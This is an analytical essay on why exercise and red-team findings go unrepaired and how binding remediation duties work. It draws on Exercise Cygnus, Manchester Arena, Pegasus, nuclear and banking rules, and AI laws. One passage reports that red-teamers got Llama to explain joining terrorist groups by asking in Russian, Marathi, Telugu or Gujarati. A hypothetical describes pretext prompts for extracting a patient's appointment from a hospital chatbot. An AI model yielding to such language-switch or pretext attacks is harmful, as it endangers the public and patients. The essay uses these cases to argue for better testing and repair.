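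Some exercises are part discussion and part trial. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes one at JATEC, a joint NATO–Ukrainian training centre in Poland, that simulated cyber, physical and information disruptions happening at once. Participants actually had to work together at a distance, some in Poland and others in their home countries. They struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones, and the NATO teams fell short of the coordination that a real crisis would require.

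Exercises about AI can also overstate the danger, since an advocacy group may want a frightening result as much as a power company wants a reassuring one. The Center for AI Policy campaigned for AI regulation. In its *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*, the group's director called a discussion with emergency-call and public-safety officials a "wake-up call" about a threat that was outpacing preparedness. The director may be right, but the group already believed this before the exercise.

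One safeguard is to leave the players unsure whether there is an emergency, much as exercises at American nuclear plants must now include some accidents with no radioactive release. *Responding to the Unknown*, an account of a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a scenario built on ambiguous intelligence about a potential loss of control at an AI laboratory. Players given such evidence can fail by overreacting or by waiting too long.

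### The case for talking it through

Tabletop exercises are easy to repeat. RAND's players needed two hours and no preparation, so its researchers could try the same scenario with different groups. A live shutdown takes engineers away from their work and may interrupt customers. Much of that effort would be wasted if the company learned only that two managers both claimed authority over the shutdown, which it could have discovered in a discussion.

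Discussion also introduces people who will need to work together in an emergency. According to Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together*, the June 2024 exercise helped CISA identify whom to contact at companies about AI incidents. This is a modest result, but it could save hours during an attack.

Organisers can state these limits openly. The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) includes exercises on unclear accountability, incorrect AI outputs and supplier problems. It is for people without technical expertise and describes the exercises as "guided discussion, not technical problem‑solving". A hospital could use it to find out who is accountable when its chatbot gives bad advice, and that description makes clear that the exercise would not test whether anyone could turn the chatbot off.

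Publishing some exercise findings, such as which servers don't respond to the stop command, would help attackers, just as publishing red-teaming attacks can. But RAND published its players' doubts in general terms, and CISA put the scenario of its first exercise online. A developer could similarly disclose when it last tried a shutdown, whether it met its own time limit and whether it has fixed the faults it found.

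## Findings that nobody acts on

A company that times a real shutdown and misses its own limit still has to change the command. Likewise, the hospital still has to reduce the fifty minutes that paper drug orders took in its drill.

### Where a finding disappears

Suppose an order takes fifty minutes during the exercise, and the hospital's own limit is twenty. The evaluator may never write this down, because the debrief ran late and people mostly talked about parking. If she does, the draft goes to the head of nursing for comment, and "fifty minutes against a limit of twenty" is changed to "scope to streamline the ordering pathway". The new wording is accurate, but it wouldn't persuade anyone to pay for a second runner.

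The report may go only to the people who attended, so the pharmacy's night staff never see it. If they do see it, the action may be assigned to "wards and pharmacy", and each waits for the other. If the pharmacy accepts the job, it may have no money for a second runner. Somebody may eventually send a memo reminding staff to deliver paper orders promptly and mark the action complete. The hospital can then show inspectors a file of follow-up on its exercises, but it still doesn't have a second runner.

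### Exercise Cygnus

The British government lost findings in several of these ways after Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in October 2016. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024), reconstructs what happened.

The organisers built Cygnus around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. More than 950 people took part. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other departments, the devolved governments, the health service, six prisons and eight of the 42 local resilience forums, where councils, emergency services and other public bodies plan together.

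An inadequate response could fail this scenario, and the exercise report said bluntly that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The report drew four main conclusions, including this one, and supported them with 22 detailed lessons. The health service and social care could not expand quickly enough. Officials relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu outbreak instead of using the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would then have needed a good deal of support.

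Cygnus itself covered only influenza, and its scenario started too late for anyone to practise stopping the virus from spreading. A government that had implemented all 22 of its lessons would still have had no system for testing and tracing millions of people.

### What became of the 22 lessons

In February 2017 a sub-committee of the UK's National Security Council discussed Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic. Prime Minister Theresa May noted that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. But according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic.

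The sub-committee agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. It also asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to continue the work. The board's work plan, dated that April, left out all three ideas.

By August, the official in charge of civil emergencies was warning of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". All the work was due to be finished by early 2018. In April 2018, two ministers wrote to colleagues that a lot had been achieved, and promised another update in early 2019. The sub-committee that had commissioned the work never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. It next met on 23 January 2020.

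Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him, because there was a structure with resources to get the work done. The board was supposed to repair the weaknesses, but it had become a reason not to worry about them. People can mistake the existence of a follow-up board for protection as easily as they can a passed drill.

Many people who could have used the findings never saw them. The exercise report listed every local resilience forum as a recipient, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, got it only in 2020, after another organisation went to court. The Royal College of Nursing and private care-home operators could not learn from it either.

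In February 2016, a smaller exercise called Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the resulting actions to somebody but did not. Officials partly completed some of them, but never produced a planned briefing on how South Korea had dealt with MERS or a plan for quarantine. The Local Government Association did not learn of the exercise until autumn 2022.

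In June 2020, the government counted how many of the 22 Cygnus lessons it had completed, in a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later released. It had fully addressed eight and partially addressed six, and was still working on the other eight. The Inquiry therefore describes 14 of the 22 as incomplete, but it would be equally accurate to say that the government had at least partially addressed 14. There is no count for January 2020, when Covid-19 arrived, but the position then was probably no better, since officials may have finished some of the work during the first months of the pandemic. Scotland, which kept its own tally, had eight of the 22 outstanding when the pandemic struck, including more capacity in social care and the fitting of protective masks.

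Even the lessons described as "fully addressed" may not have been. The June document matched each lesson to work on policies and plans, so a lesson could count as addressed once somebody had written the right plan, whether or not anyone had tried it.

The Inquiry found in 2024 that governments across the UK had concentrated on holding exercises and producing reports, which "became an end in themselves rather than a means of learning lessons". It concluded that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on past exercises and run them under the improved system that the Inquiry recommends. That seems right for social care and quarantine, which the exercises had raised. It is less clear how much the Cygnus lessons alone would have helped, given what Cygnus left out. The follow-up did produce some useful work, including a draft emergency bill and plans for managing excess deaths.

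### Manchester, 2016 and 2017

Cygnus produced findings for dozens of organisations, which helps explain some of the confusion, but the most important finding of Exercise Winchester Accord concerned a single job in one police force.

In May 2016, Manchester's emergency services rehearsed an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. Early in such an attack, a Greater Manchester Police inspector called the Force Duty Officer runs the police response from the control room and has to direct armed officers while keeping the fire and ambulance services informed. In the exercise, the officer became overwhelmed, and the services did not work together well.

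On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a concert ended at Manchester Arena. The Force Duty Officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, declared Operation Plato, the response to a roaming terrorist attack, but did not tell the other emergency services. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, found that 26 minutes after the explosion Sexton was struggling with his different roles and was hard to reach by telephone. Saunders concluded that he "simply had too much to do," The Independent reported. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists the control rooms' lack of a shared radio channel among 12 main failures. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena.

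Paul Greaney, the lead lawyer for the Manchester Arena inquiry, told a hearing that earlier exercises had revealed several problems and that "to a greater or lesser extent all of these issues arose" on the night of the bombing, according to The Independent. One of those exercises, in July 2016, had simulated an attack in the City Room, the foyer where the bomb later went off. After the inquiry's chairman, John Saunders, published his findings on the emergency response, Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the Force Duty Officer.

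Sexton, however, told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed and had deliberately kept the declaration from the other services because he feared they would not send their people into the City Room. If so, a lighter workload would not have changed his decision, though it might have left someone free to answer the telephone. Saunders did not accept that Sexton was coping.

Greater Manchester Police had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing, so a shortage of exercises was not the problem. Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle either, judging by the changes made afterward. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* describes a dedicated radio channel that links the services and their control rooms at all hours, and a fire liaison officer who now works alongside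 the Force Duty Officer. A fire officer could have been moved into the police control room in the summer of 2016.

### Pegasus and the return of the pandemic exercise

Britain's next big pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025. Its scenario involved a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a statement to Parliament reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament (2025). Participants dealt with the virus's emergence on 18 September, its containment on 9 October and its mitigation on 30 October. Pegasus therefore included the early stage that Cygnus skipped.

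The scale was also much larger. In a House of Lords debate in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the government minister Baroness Anderson said each phase had involved 6,000 professionals, and that 2,000 members of the public had contributed through surveys and focus groups. The Conservative peer Baroness Finn objected that single days with weeks between them could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. Anderson replied that part of the purpose was to make sure people knew each other and processes were in place, which had not always been the case in the last pandemic.

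The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise. The third phase of Pegasus ended in October 2025, and the full report is due in winter 2026, more than a year later. The government can say that the exercise was not over, because it had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026, but by that reasoning findings about the first day could go unpublished for almost a year while the exercise continued. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a progress update, repeats a commitment to publish lessons from its own exercises within six months, "to the extent possible".

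The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published in March, draws on some early findings from Pegasus, ahead of the report. It replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, which officials were supposed to review after Cygnus, more than nine years earlier. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the government promises services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and bigger stockpiles of the chemicals and equipment that testing needs. It is hard to tell how much of this came from Pegasus, because the government also drew on the pandemic and the Inquiry. The improvements in England are due by 2030 and are still mostly plans.

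Local organisations have reported problems that remain unresolved. Seventeen local resilience forums gave feedback on Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to prepare for Pegasus, and The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* quotes their complaint of "widespread and repeated uncertainty" about decision-making. In the January debate, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Scriven said that Pegasus had left forums clearer about their roles but without the money to keep the staff they had trained. Asked for a multi-year funding settlement, Anderson pointed to £460 million for health and a pilot scheme for some forums, and said she hoped other funding questions would follow.

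The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, called the country "underprepared". The committee counted dozens of resilience committees, strategies and action plans, most of them unconnected to the others. Findings from Pegasus could be sent to many committees or included in many plans, as was also true of findings from Cygnus.

### The AI report that nobody published

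A government can also let a system's owners see its faults but withhold them from everyone else. That may have happened to the findings of an exercise that NIST, the US standards agency, ran with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The exercise took place in October 2024 at a computer-security conference in Arlington, Virginia.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account. Any adult living in the United States could enter an online qualifying round, and 457 people enrolled. They tried, for example, to make a meal-planning system give harmful advice about food. The organisers picked the red team for Arlington from the 30 highest scorers and divided it into two groups. Four companies supplied the systems. The red team had to provoke failures in six categories of risk taken from NIST's guidance, and judge whether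 the guidance was useful for red-teaming.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises the magazine WIRED's August 2025 reporting on the study. About 40 researchers tested Meta's language model Llama, the AI model-building platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence. In two days they found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. They got Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, and got other systems to reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks. They also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use.

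The participants wrote a report, but NIST never released it. One of them confirms this in a short post, *unofficial publication* (2025), adding that it was January 2025 and readers could draw their own conclusions. Several people told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. One participant suspected hostility to anything related to diversity, and another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. It is well established that the report was not published, but the explanations come mostly from anonymous sources.

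The damage is also hard to measure, because company representatives attended the exercise and the owners of the four systems may have repaired them within weeks. Other developers could not check whether their own models had the same weakness in Gujarati, and organisations using NIST's guidance did not learn which categories had failed. Kennedy and colleagues published the design of the exercise, but not the count of 139 or the individual flaws. In July 2025, the Trump administration called for this kind of testing in its AI action plan, but the results of this exercise were still unpublished.

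### When findings did change an AI system

Developers have acted on other findings. In 2025, OpenAI described tests of its products by American and British government teams, CyberScoop reported. The American team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Developers made two larger decisions the following year, when Anthropic chose to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release and OpenAI chose to slow work on Astra.

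A finding inside an AI company has to go through fewer people before someone can act on it than the findings from Cygnus did. The company that owns the model can usually change it, and the person who decides on a release may work near the testers. The fewest people are involved when an engineer can repair the flaw without delaying anything. Managers in the Chinese companies that Ren and colleagues studied were much less receptive to findings about faults in the basic design.

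Nobody knows how often developers act on what red teams find. Companies have little reason to announce a small repair and even less to announce that they ignored a warning, so both are missing from the public record. Outsiders learn about the successes mostly from the developers.

### When leaving a finding alone is reasonable

An organisation may be right not to act on a finding. Suppose the hospital's exercise shows that a second network connection would prevent one serious outage every fifty years. The outage would cost £2 million, so the connection is worth about £40,000 a year. If it costs £400,000 a year, the managers should not buy it and should spend the money on nurses instead.

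The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that elected politicians have to weigh the certain expense of preparing against an uncertain disaster, but considers that investment in testing and tracing would "plainly have been worthwhile", given what the pandemic cost. That judgement is easier to make after a pandemic than before one. But ministers accepted the work that followed from Cygnus, called pandemic influenza the country's greatest risk, and then let the meetings stop without ever deciding to reject the exercise's lessons. An explicit refusal would at least have made clear which gaps remained.

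Exercises can also find more problems than anyone can fix. A developer handed 139 ways round its safeguards has to choose which to fix first, and a police force that holds 100 exercises in two years will collect a long list of problems. Some items will always be unfinished, so readers can't learn much from a count of open actions unless they know which ones they are. The items left unfinished after Cygnus included important ones. Exercises had repeatedly flagged social care, and it was still outstanding in June 2020.

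Operation Yellowhammer did take staff from the board. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that the operation had made the government "match fit" for Covid-19, since it had recruited about 15,000 extra people who could move to the pandemic response. Officials also understood medical supply chains better because of it. Moving people from preparing for a pandemic that might not come to preparing for an EU departure with a set date was defensible. But it does not explain the whole delay, because the board was already going to miss its 2018 deadline before it lost staff to Yellowhammer.

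Hindsight is the hardest objection to answer. An inquiry starts from a disaster and looks back for the warning that matches it. Some of the 100 police exercises were bound to expose a weakness that mattered later, and the files probably contain many other weaknesses that nobody fixed and that never hurt anyone. In May 2016 the overworked duty officer may have been one of many problems on a list. Witnesses also remember selectively. The head of the Local Government Association said that knowing about quarantine planning "would have changed what we were doing", and he may be right, but he was speaking after a pandemic had made quarantine familiar to everyone.

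Some of the evidence does not depend on hindsight. Exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly revealed the same problems with testing, isolation and hospital capacity, so an official could have seen the pattern in 2017. The government also missed a deadline for the Cygnus work that it had known about since 2017, two years before Covid-19 emerged.

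## Making remediation binding

British ministers let the follow-up to Exercise Cygnus lapse without breaking any rule. Under binding remediation, an organisation must correct the problems an exercise finds or face consequences for leaving them.

### The parts of a repair duty

In the hospital's drill, nurses' paper drug orders took fifty minutes, against a limit of twenty. A binding duty would start with a written finding that records both numbers and a severity grade, so that a delay that could kill a patient ranks above a shortage of clipboards. The chief pharmacist would be responsible for the repair, with money for a second runner and a deadline of 90 days. Someone from outside the pharmacy would then retest it, preferably on a ward that did not take part in the first drill. If the retest failed, the hospital might have to postpone any planned maintenance that takes the network down.

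Each part prevents a particular way of avoiding the fixes. Without severity grades, the hospital could buy the clipboards first and truthfully report that it had fixed most of its findings. Without an outside retest, the pharmacist could close the finding with a memo. And if nothing happens when the deadline passes, the deadline only states when the hospital expects to finish.

### Nuclear plants in the United States

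Most of these elements apply to American nuclear plants. *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant to hold a formal critique after each drill or exercise in which staff practise key skills, and to correct any weakness the critique identifies. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors independently observe the large biennial exercise and its critique, so they can compare the plant's list of weaknesses with their own.

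The NRC's manual for inspectors, *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), defines a weakness as performance that would have kept the plant from carrying out its emergency plan effectively in a real accident. Plants typically have 90 days to correct a weakness in the functions most important to the public, such as classifying the emergency or recommending an evacuation, and 180 days for other required functions. These deadlines are flexible guidelines. If a correction is overdue, the inspector first looks at the reasons and can pursue a finding if the plant is not making its best effort. When a serious weakness recurs because the plant failed to correct it, the finding can be "white", the second-lowest colour on the NRC's scale, which brings extra inspections.

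Inspectors also watch for controllers who coach players past a mistake, as the pharmacist did by phone in the hospital drill. If the plant's critique then omits the weakness that the coaching hid, the omission becomes a finding. A team that declares the correct emergency class based on faulty information also has a weakness to correct.

According to the manual, a successful retest by "one well-drilled team" may not show that a plant has fixed a weakness. The same doubt applied to TEPCO's hand-picked team in October 2018. A single recurrence of the weakness also doesn't prove that the fix failed. Inspectors are supposed to look at the plant's record over a whole inspection cycle, including real events and the causes the plant identified.

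A plant must hold a remedial exercise if its biennial exercise goes so badly that the NRC cannot conclude that the plant could protect the public, or that its staff have kept their key skills. Under the manual, a scenario too easy to assess the staff properly can also lead to a remedial exercise.

State and county agencies handle the response outside the plant, and FEMA evaluates them. The most serious result is a Level 1 finding, a failure that could mean people living nearby would not be adequately protected. FEMA's agreement with the NRC, *Appendix A to Part 353* of the Code of Federal Regulations, still calls this a "deficiency". Agencies "should" correct a deficiency within 120 days, through a remedial exercise or by other means. FEMA notifies the state and the NRC within 10 days of the exercise, and the NRC checks progress about 60 days after that.

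"Should" is weaker than a duty, but the NRC also has a stronger power. If it formally finds that it no longer has reasonable assurance that the public would be protected, a separate four-month period begins. If the problem has not been corrected by the end of that period, the commissioners decide whether to shut down the reactor or take other action. Because the NRC does not license counties, the plant's owner bears the consequences of a county's failure. The owner therefore has a good reason to help the county fix the problem, although the owner cannot force the county to cooperate.

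### Banks in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act puts more of the outside control at the start of a test. A bank chooses which critical functions to test, and the authorities must validate that choice under Article 26, the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), where TLPT means threat-led penetration testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the technical standards, also requires the authority to approve the intelligence firm's report on likely attackers and the red team's plan. The head of the bank's control team picks at least three of the intelligence firm's proposed scenarios, and no more than one of them can depart from known threats.

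Afterwards the bank writes a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must give:

- the shortcoming and its root cause;
- the proposed repair, its priority and its expected completion date;
- the staff or department responsible;
- the risk of leaving the fault alone.

The bank proposes its own completion dates, and it may take months to submit the remediation plan. The defenders have up to ten weeks after the attack ends to deliver their report. Once the authority confirms that both teams' reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit the plan, though it can fix urgent faults at once.

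The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that other EU countries can accept the test without repeating it. A bank could receive an attestation even if the red team reached every target and the repairs had barely begun. Customers who hear about the attestation might easily assume it means the bank is secure.

Article 24 of the Act requires firms to have procedures for remedying every issue that testing reveals and for checking internally that they have done so. The technical standards do not require outsiders to retest. The next full test normally comes within three years and may cover different functions.

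Supervisors can step in sooner under Article 50, which lets them order a firm to stop breaking the rules, impose measures to make it comply and penalise it. National law sets the penalties, with ceilings from 5% of turnover in Spain to 10% in Sweden, according to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26* on the DORA TLPT website. But supervisors would have to show that a slow repair broke the law, and a missed date in the bank's own plan may not be enough.

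FEMA's voluntary guidance for civil emergency exercises looks similar on paper, because its improvement plans also have owners and deadlines.

| Part | US nuclear plants | EU banks | US civil exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded finding | Plant's critique, checked against inspectors' observations | Test reports and a summary that the authority approves | After-action report |
| Severity grade | Depends on the emergency function affected | Bank sets priorities | Four-step rating of performance |
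| Owner | Plant operator | Named staff or department | Person or organisation in the improvement plan |
| Deadline | Typically 90 or 180 days; 120 for serious off-site findings | Bank proposes dates | Organisation chooses dates |
| Outside retest | Remedial exercise after a serious failure; otherwise later inspections | No separate retest of each repair | None required |
| Consequence | Adverse findings, more inspections, possible shutdown | Supervisors' orders and penalties | None in the guidance |

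A county that misses the date in its improvement plan can write in a later one. The voluntary system may still work well where the person in charge wants the repair and has the money. It also lets a county drop a poor idea without persuading a regulator, which is useful when an exercise produces fifty recommendations.

### AI law in December 2026

AI companies face much looser duties. Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a repair duty. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate the risks. The Act does not set a pass mark or a deadline for repairs.

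Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the company must hold it back, restrict it or add safeguards, then reassess the risk before going ahead. This resembles a repair and a retest, but the company sets its own limit and makes the final assessment. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions.

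Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. An earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according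 to a California Legislature analysis.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but will not take effect until January 2027. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a framework must describe how the developer looks for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews them before releasing a model. The developer must publish summaries of the results and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. The amendments also dropped the original Act's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

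| Law | Testing | Disclosure | Repair | Halt | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required, including adversarial testing | Mostly to regulators | Must mitigate systemic risks; no fixed deadline | Commission can restrict or recall a model | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's framework provides | Public framework and summaries of results | As the framework provides | Only if the framework promises one | State attorney general |
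| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As the framework provides | Public framework and summaries of results | As the framework provides | Only if the framework promises one | State attorney general, with an office in the financial regulator |

The state laws can still bind a company to repair faults, because both penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If a developer's framework promises that no model will go on sale until a repair has passed an outside retest, the attorney general can sue the developer for breaking that promise. This gives a cautious company's promises some force, but also gives every company a reason to promise less. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that changes its framework has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification.

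Both state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with a more efficient method could build an equally dangerous model below that threshold.

New York legislators have proposed filling some of the gaps. One bill, which was in a Senate committee in May according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Another Senate bill would make large developers hire an outside verifier each year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. A verifier could catch a company that skipped a promised retest, but could do little if the company's framework didn't promise retests.

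### Retesting a repaired chatbot

A retest has to be large enough to support the decision that depends on it. Suppose a red team poses as a patient's former partner, and the hospital's chatbot reveals something about her appointment in 12 of 200 attempts. That 6% rate exceeds the hospital's release limit of 1%, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 10%. The hospital postpones the launch and its engineers fix the fault.

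The red team then makes 200 new attempts, and none causes a leak. By the 3/n rule, 200 clean attempts lower the upper bound on the leak rate only to about 1.5%. A chatbot that leaked exactly 1% of the time would get through 200 attempts without a leak about 13% of the time. The hospital needs about 300 clean attempts to lower the bound to 1%.

The hospital should choose the number of attempts before it starts testing. If it keeps testing after a leak until the figures improve, it gives a bad chatbot extra chances to pass. The strict test, with 300 attempts and no leaks allowed, would also fail a good chatbot with a true leak rate of 0.2% about 45% of the time. A longer test, with 1,000 attempts and up to four leaks allowed, enforces the same 1% limit at the same confidence and would pass that chatbot about 95% of the time.

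This arithmetic fails if the red team reuses its old prompts. The engineers have seen the 12 successful ones and may have only blocked anyone who writes "I'm her husband". The old prompts would then all fail, but someone who wrote "I'm driving her on Tuesday, what time should we leave?" would still get an answer. The testers should rerun the 12 to confirm that the repair works on them, but count only new attempts towards the 300. People who have not seen the repair should write those attempts, using the same threat model as before.

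A few other testers should know about the repair and try to get around it, as a persistent former partner would. Their attempts can reveal flaws but should not count toward the estimated rate, because these testers target the weakest spot. Since a chatbot that refused everyone would pass the retest, the hospital also has to check that patients can still find their own appointments.

### Do penalties make organisations hide failures?

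A manager who must repair whatever a drill reveals can save money by choosing a drill that reveals less. Suppose a harsh scenario would probably expose £200,000 worth of repairs and a mild one £20,000. If the repairs come out of the manager's own budget, choosing the mild scenario saves £180,000, before counting any fine.

Organisations already behave like this without a binding duty. In Ren and colleagues' study, a boss who wanted to avoid trouble hinted that the defenders should win, and heavy penalties would have made the trouble worse. TEPCO chose an experienced team after it received a C grade, which also suggests that grading affects who takes part.

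Regulators can punish organisations for leaving a fault unrepaired but not for finding it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for mistakes by emergency staff. A plant does not commit a violation by recording a weakness in its own critique, but it does if it misses the weakness or fails to correct it in time. Hiding a bad performance is therefore riskier than admitting it, provided the inspectors are likely to notice.

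The protection is incomplete. If an exercise shows that the emergency plan or equipment is itself inadequate, inspectors treat that as a failure to comply, even when the plant found it first. The NRC also tracks how often staff make important decisions correctly in drills, so an honest failure can lower a plant's score. A plant might also label an awkward weakness an "enhancement suggestion", which has no deadline, so inspectors have to check how the plant sorted its evaluators' comments.

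Sparing the hospital a fine would not pay for the second runner either. Managers would still have a reason to choose a mild scenario, so someone else should choose the scenario. The EU's rules partly do this, but the bank pays the intelligence firm and picks from the scenarios it proposes, so the main safeguard is the authority's approval. American nuclear plants write their own scenarios and send them to the NRC in advance. But outsiders may miss what the staff know, such as which ward's printer always jams. The hospital could let nurses suggest weak points in confidence and have an outsider build the scenario around some of those weak points.

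People also report more when they do not expect punishment. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes without penalty. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase is strong evidence of greater candour, but it does not show that flights became safer.

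The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a bank's test supervise that bank while the test is under way. Bank staff may speak more freely to someone who is not also judging them. The separation is only partial, because the Commission's standards also call for those officials to cooperate closely with the bank's supervisors on the findings and the repair plan.

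SB 53 protects AI developers' employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the late amendments that reduced the penalties also removed contractors from this protection. Outside red-teamers often work as contractors, so some of the people best placed to report that a company ignored their findings may not be covered.

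Publishing repair rates would put pressure on organisations without fining them, but a single percentage is easy to manipulate. A hospital that had fixed 18 of 20 faults could report 90% while the drug orders still took fifty minutes. A hospital that chose a mild scenario, then found and fixed a single fault, could report 100%. A useful report would show overdue repairs by severity, how many repairs passed an outside retest, and who wrote the scenario. New York's annual reports on AI, due from 2028, must include anonymised information about serious incidents but do not have to include a count of repairs.

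### The evidence so far

There is little direct evidence that binding repair duties improve results in real emergencies or attacks. The newest laws could hardly have produced any yet. EU financial firms have until January 2028 to complete their first round of required tests, according to DORA TLPT, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect.

The American nuclear rules are much older, but serious accidents are too rare to show whether the rules work. Every large plant also follows similar rules, so there is no obvious comparison group. Good drill scores are weak evidence too, because plants have declared real emergencies late.

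The best hints come from cases described earlier. The TSA improved its process for fixing weaknesses by setting deadlines, and TEPCO improved its information sharing after a poor grade from the regulator. But neither change shows that screeners now catch more weapons or that the plant would cope better with a real accident.

Supervisors could get better evidence fairly cheaply by retesting a random sample of the repairs that banks have marked complete. If one in five no longer worked, supervisors would know that the completion figures overstated how well the banks were protected. They could then compare banks that expected a retest with banks that did not, which would begin to show whether expecting one makes repairs last.
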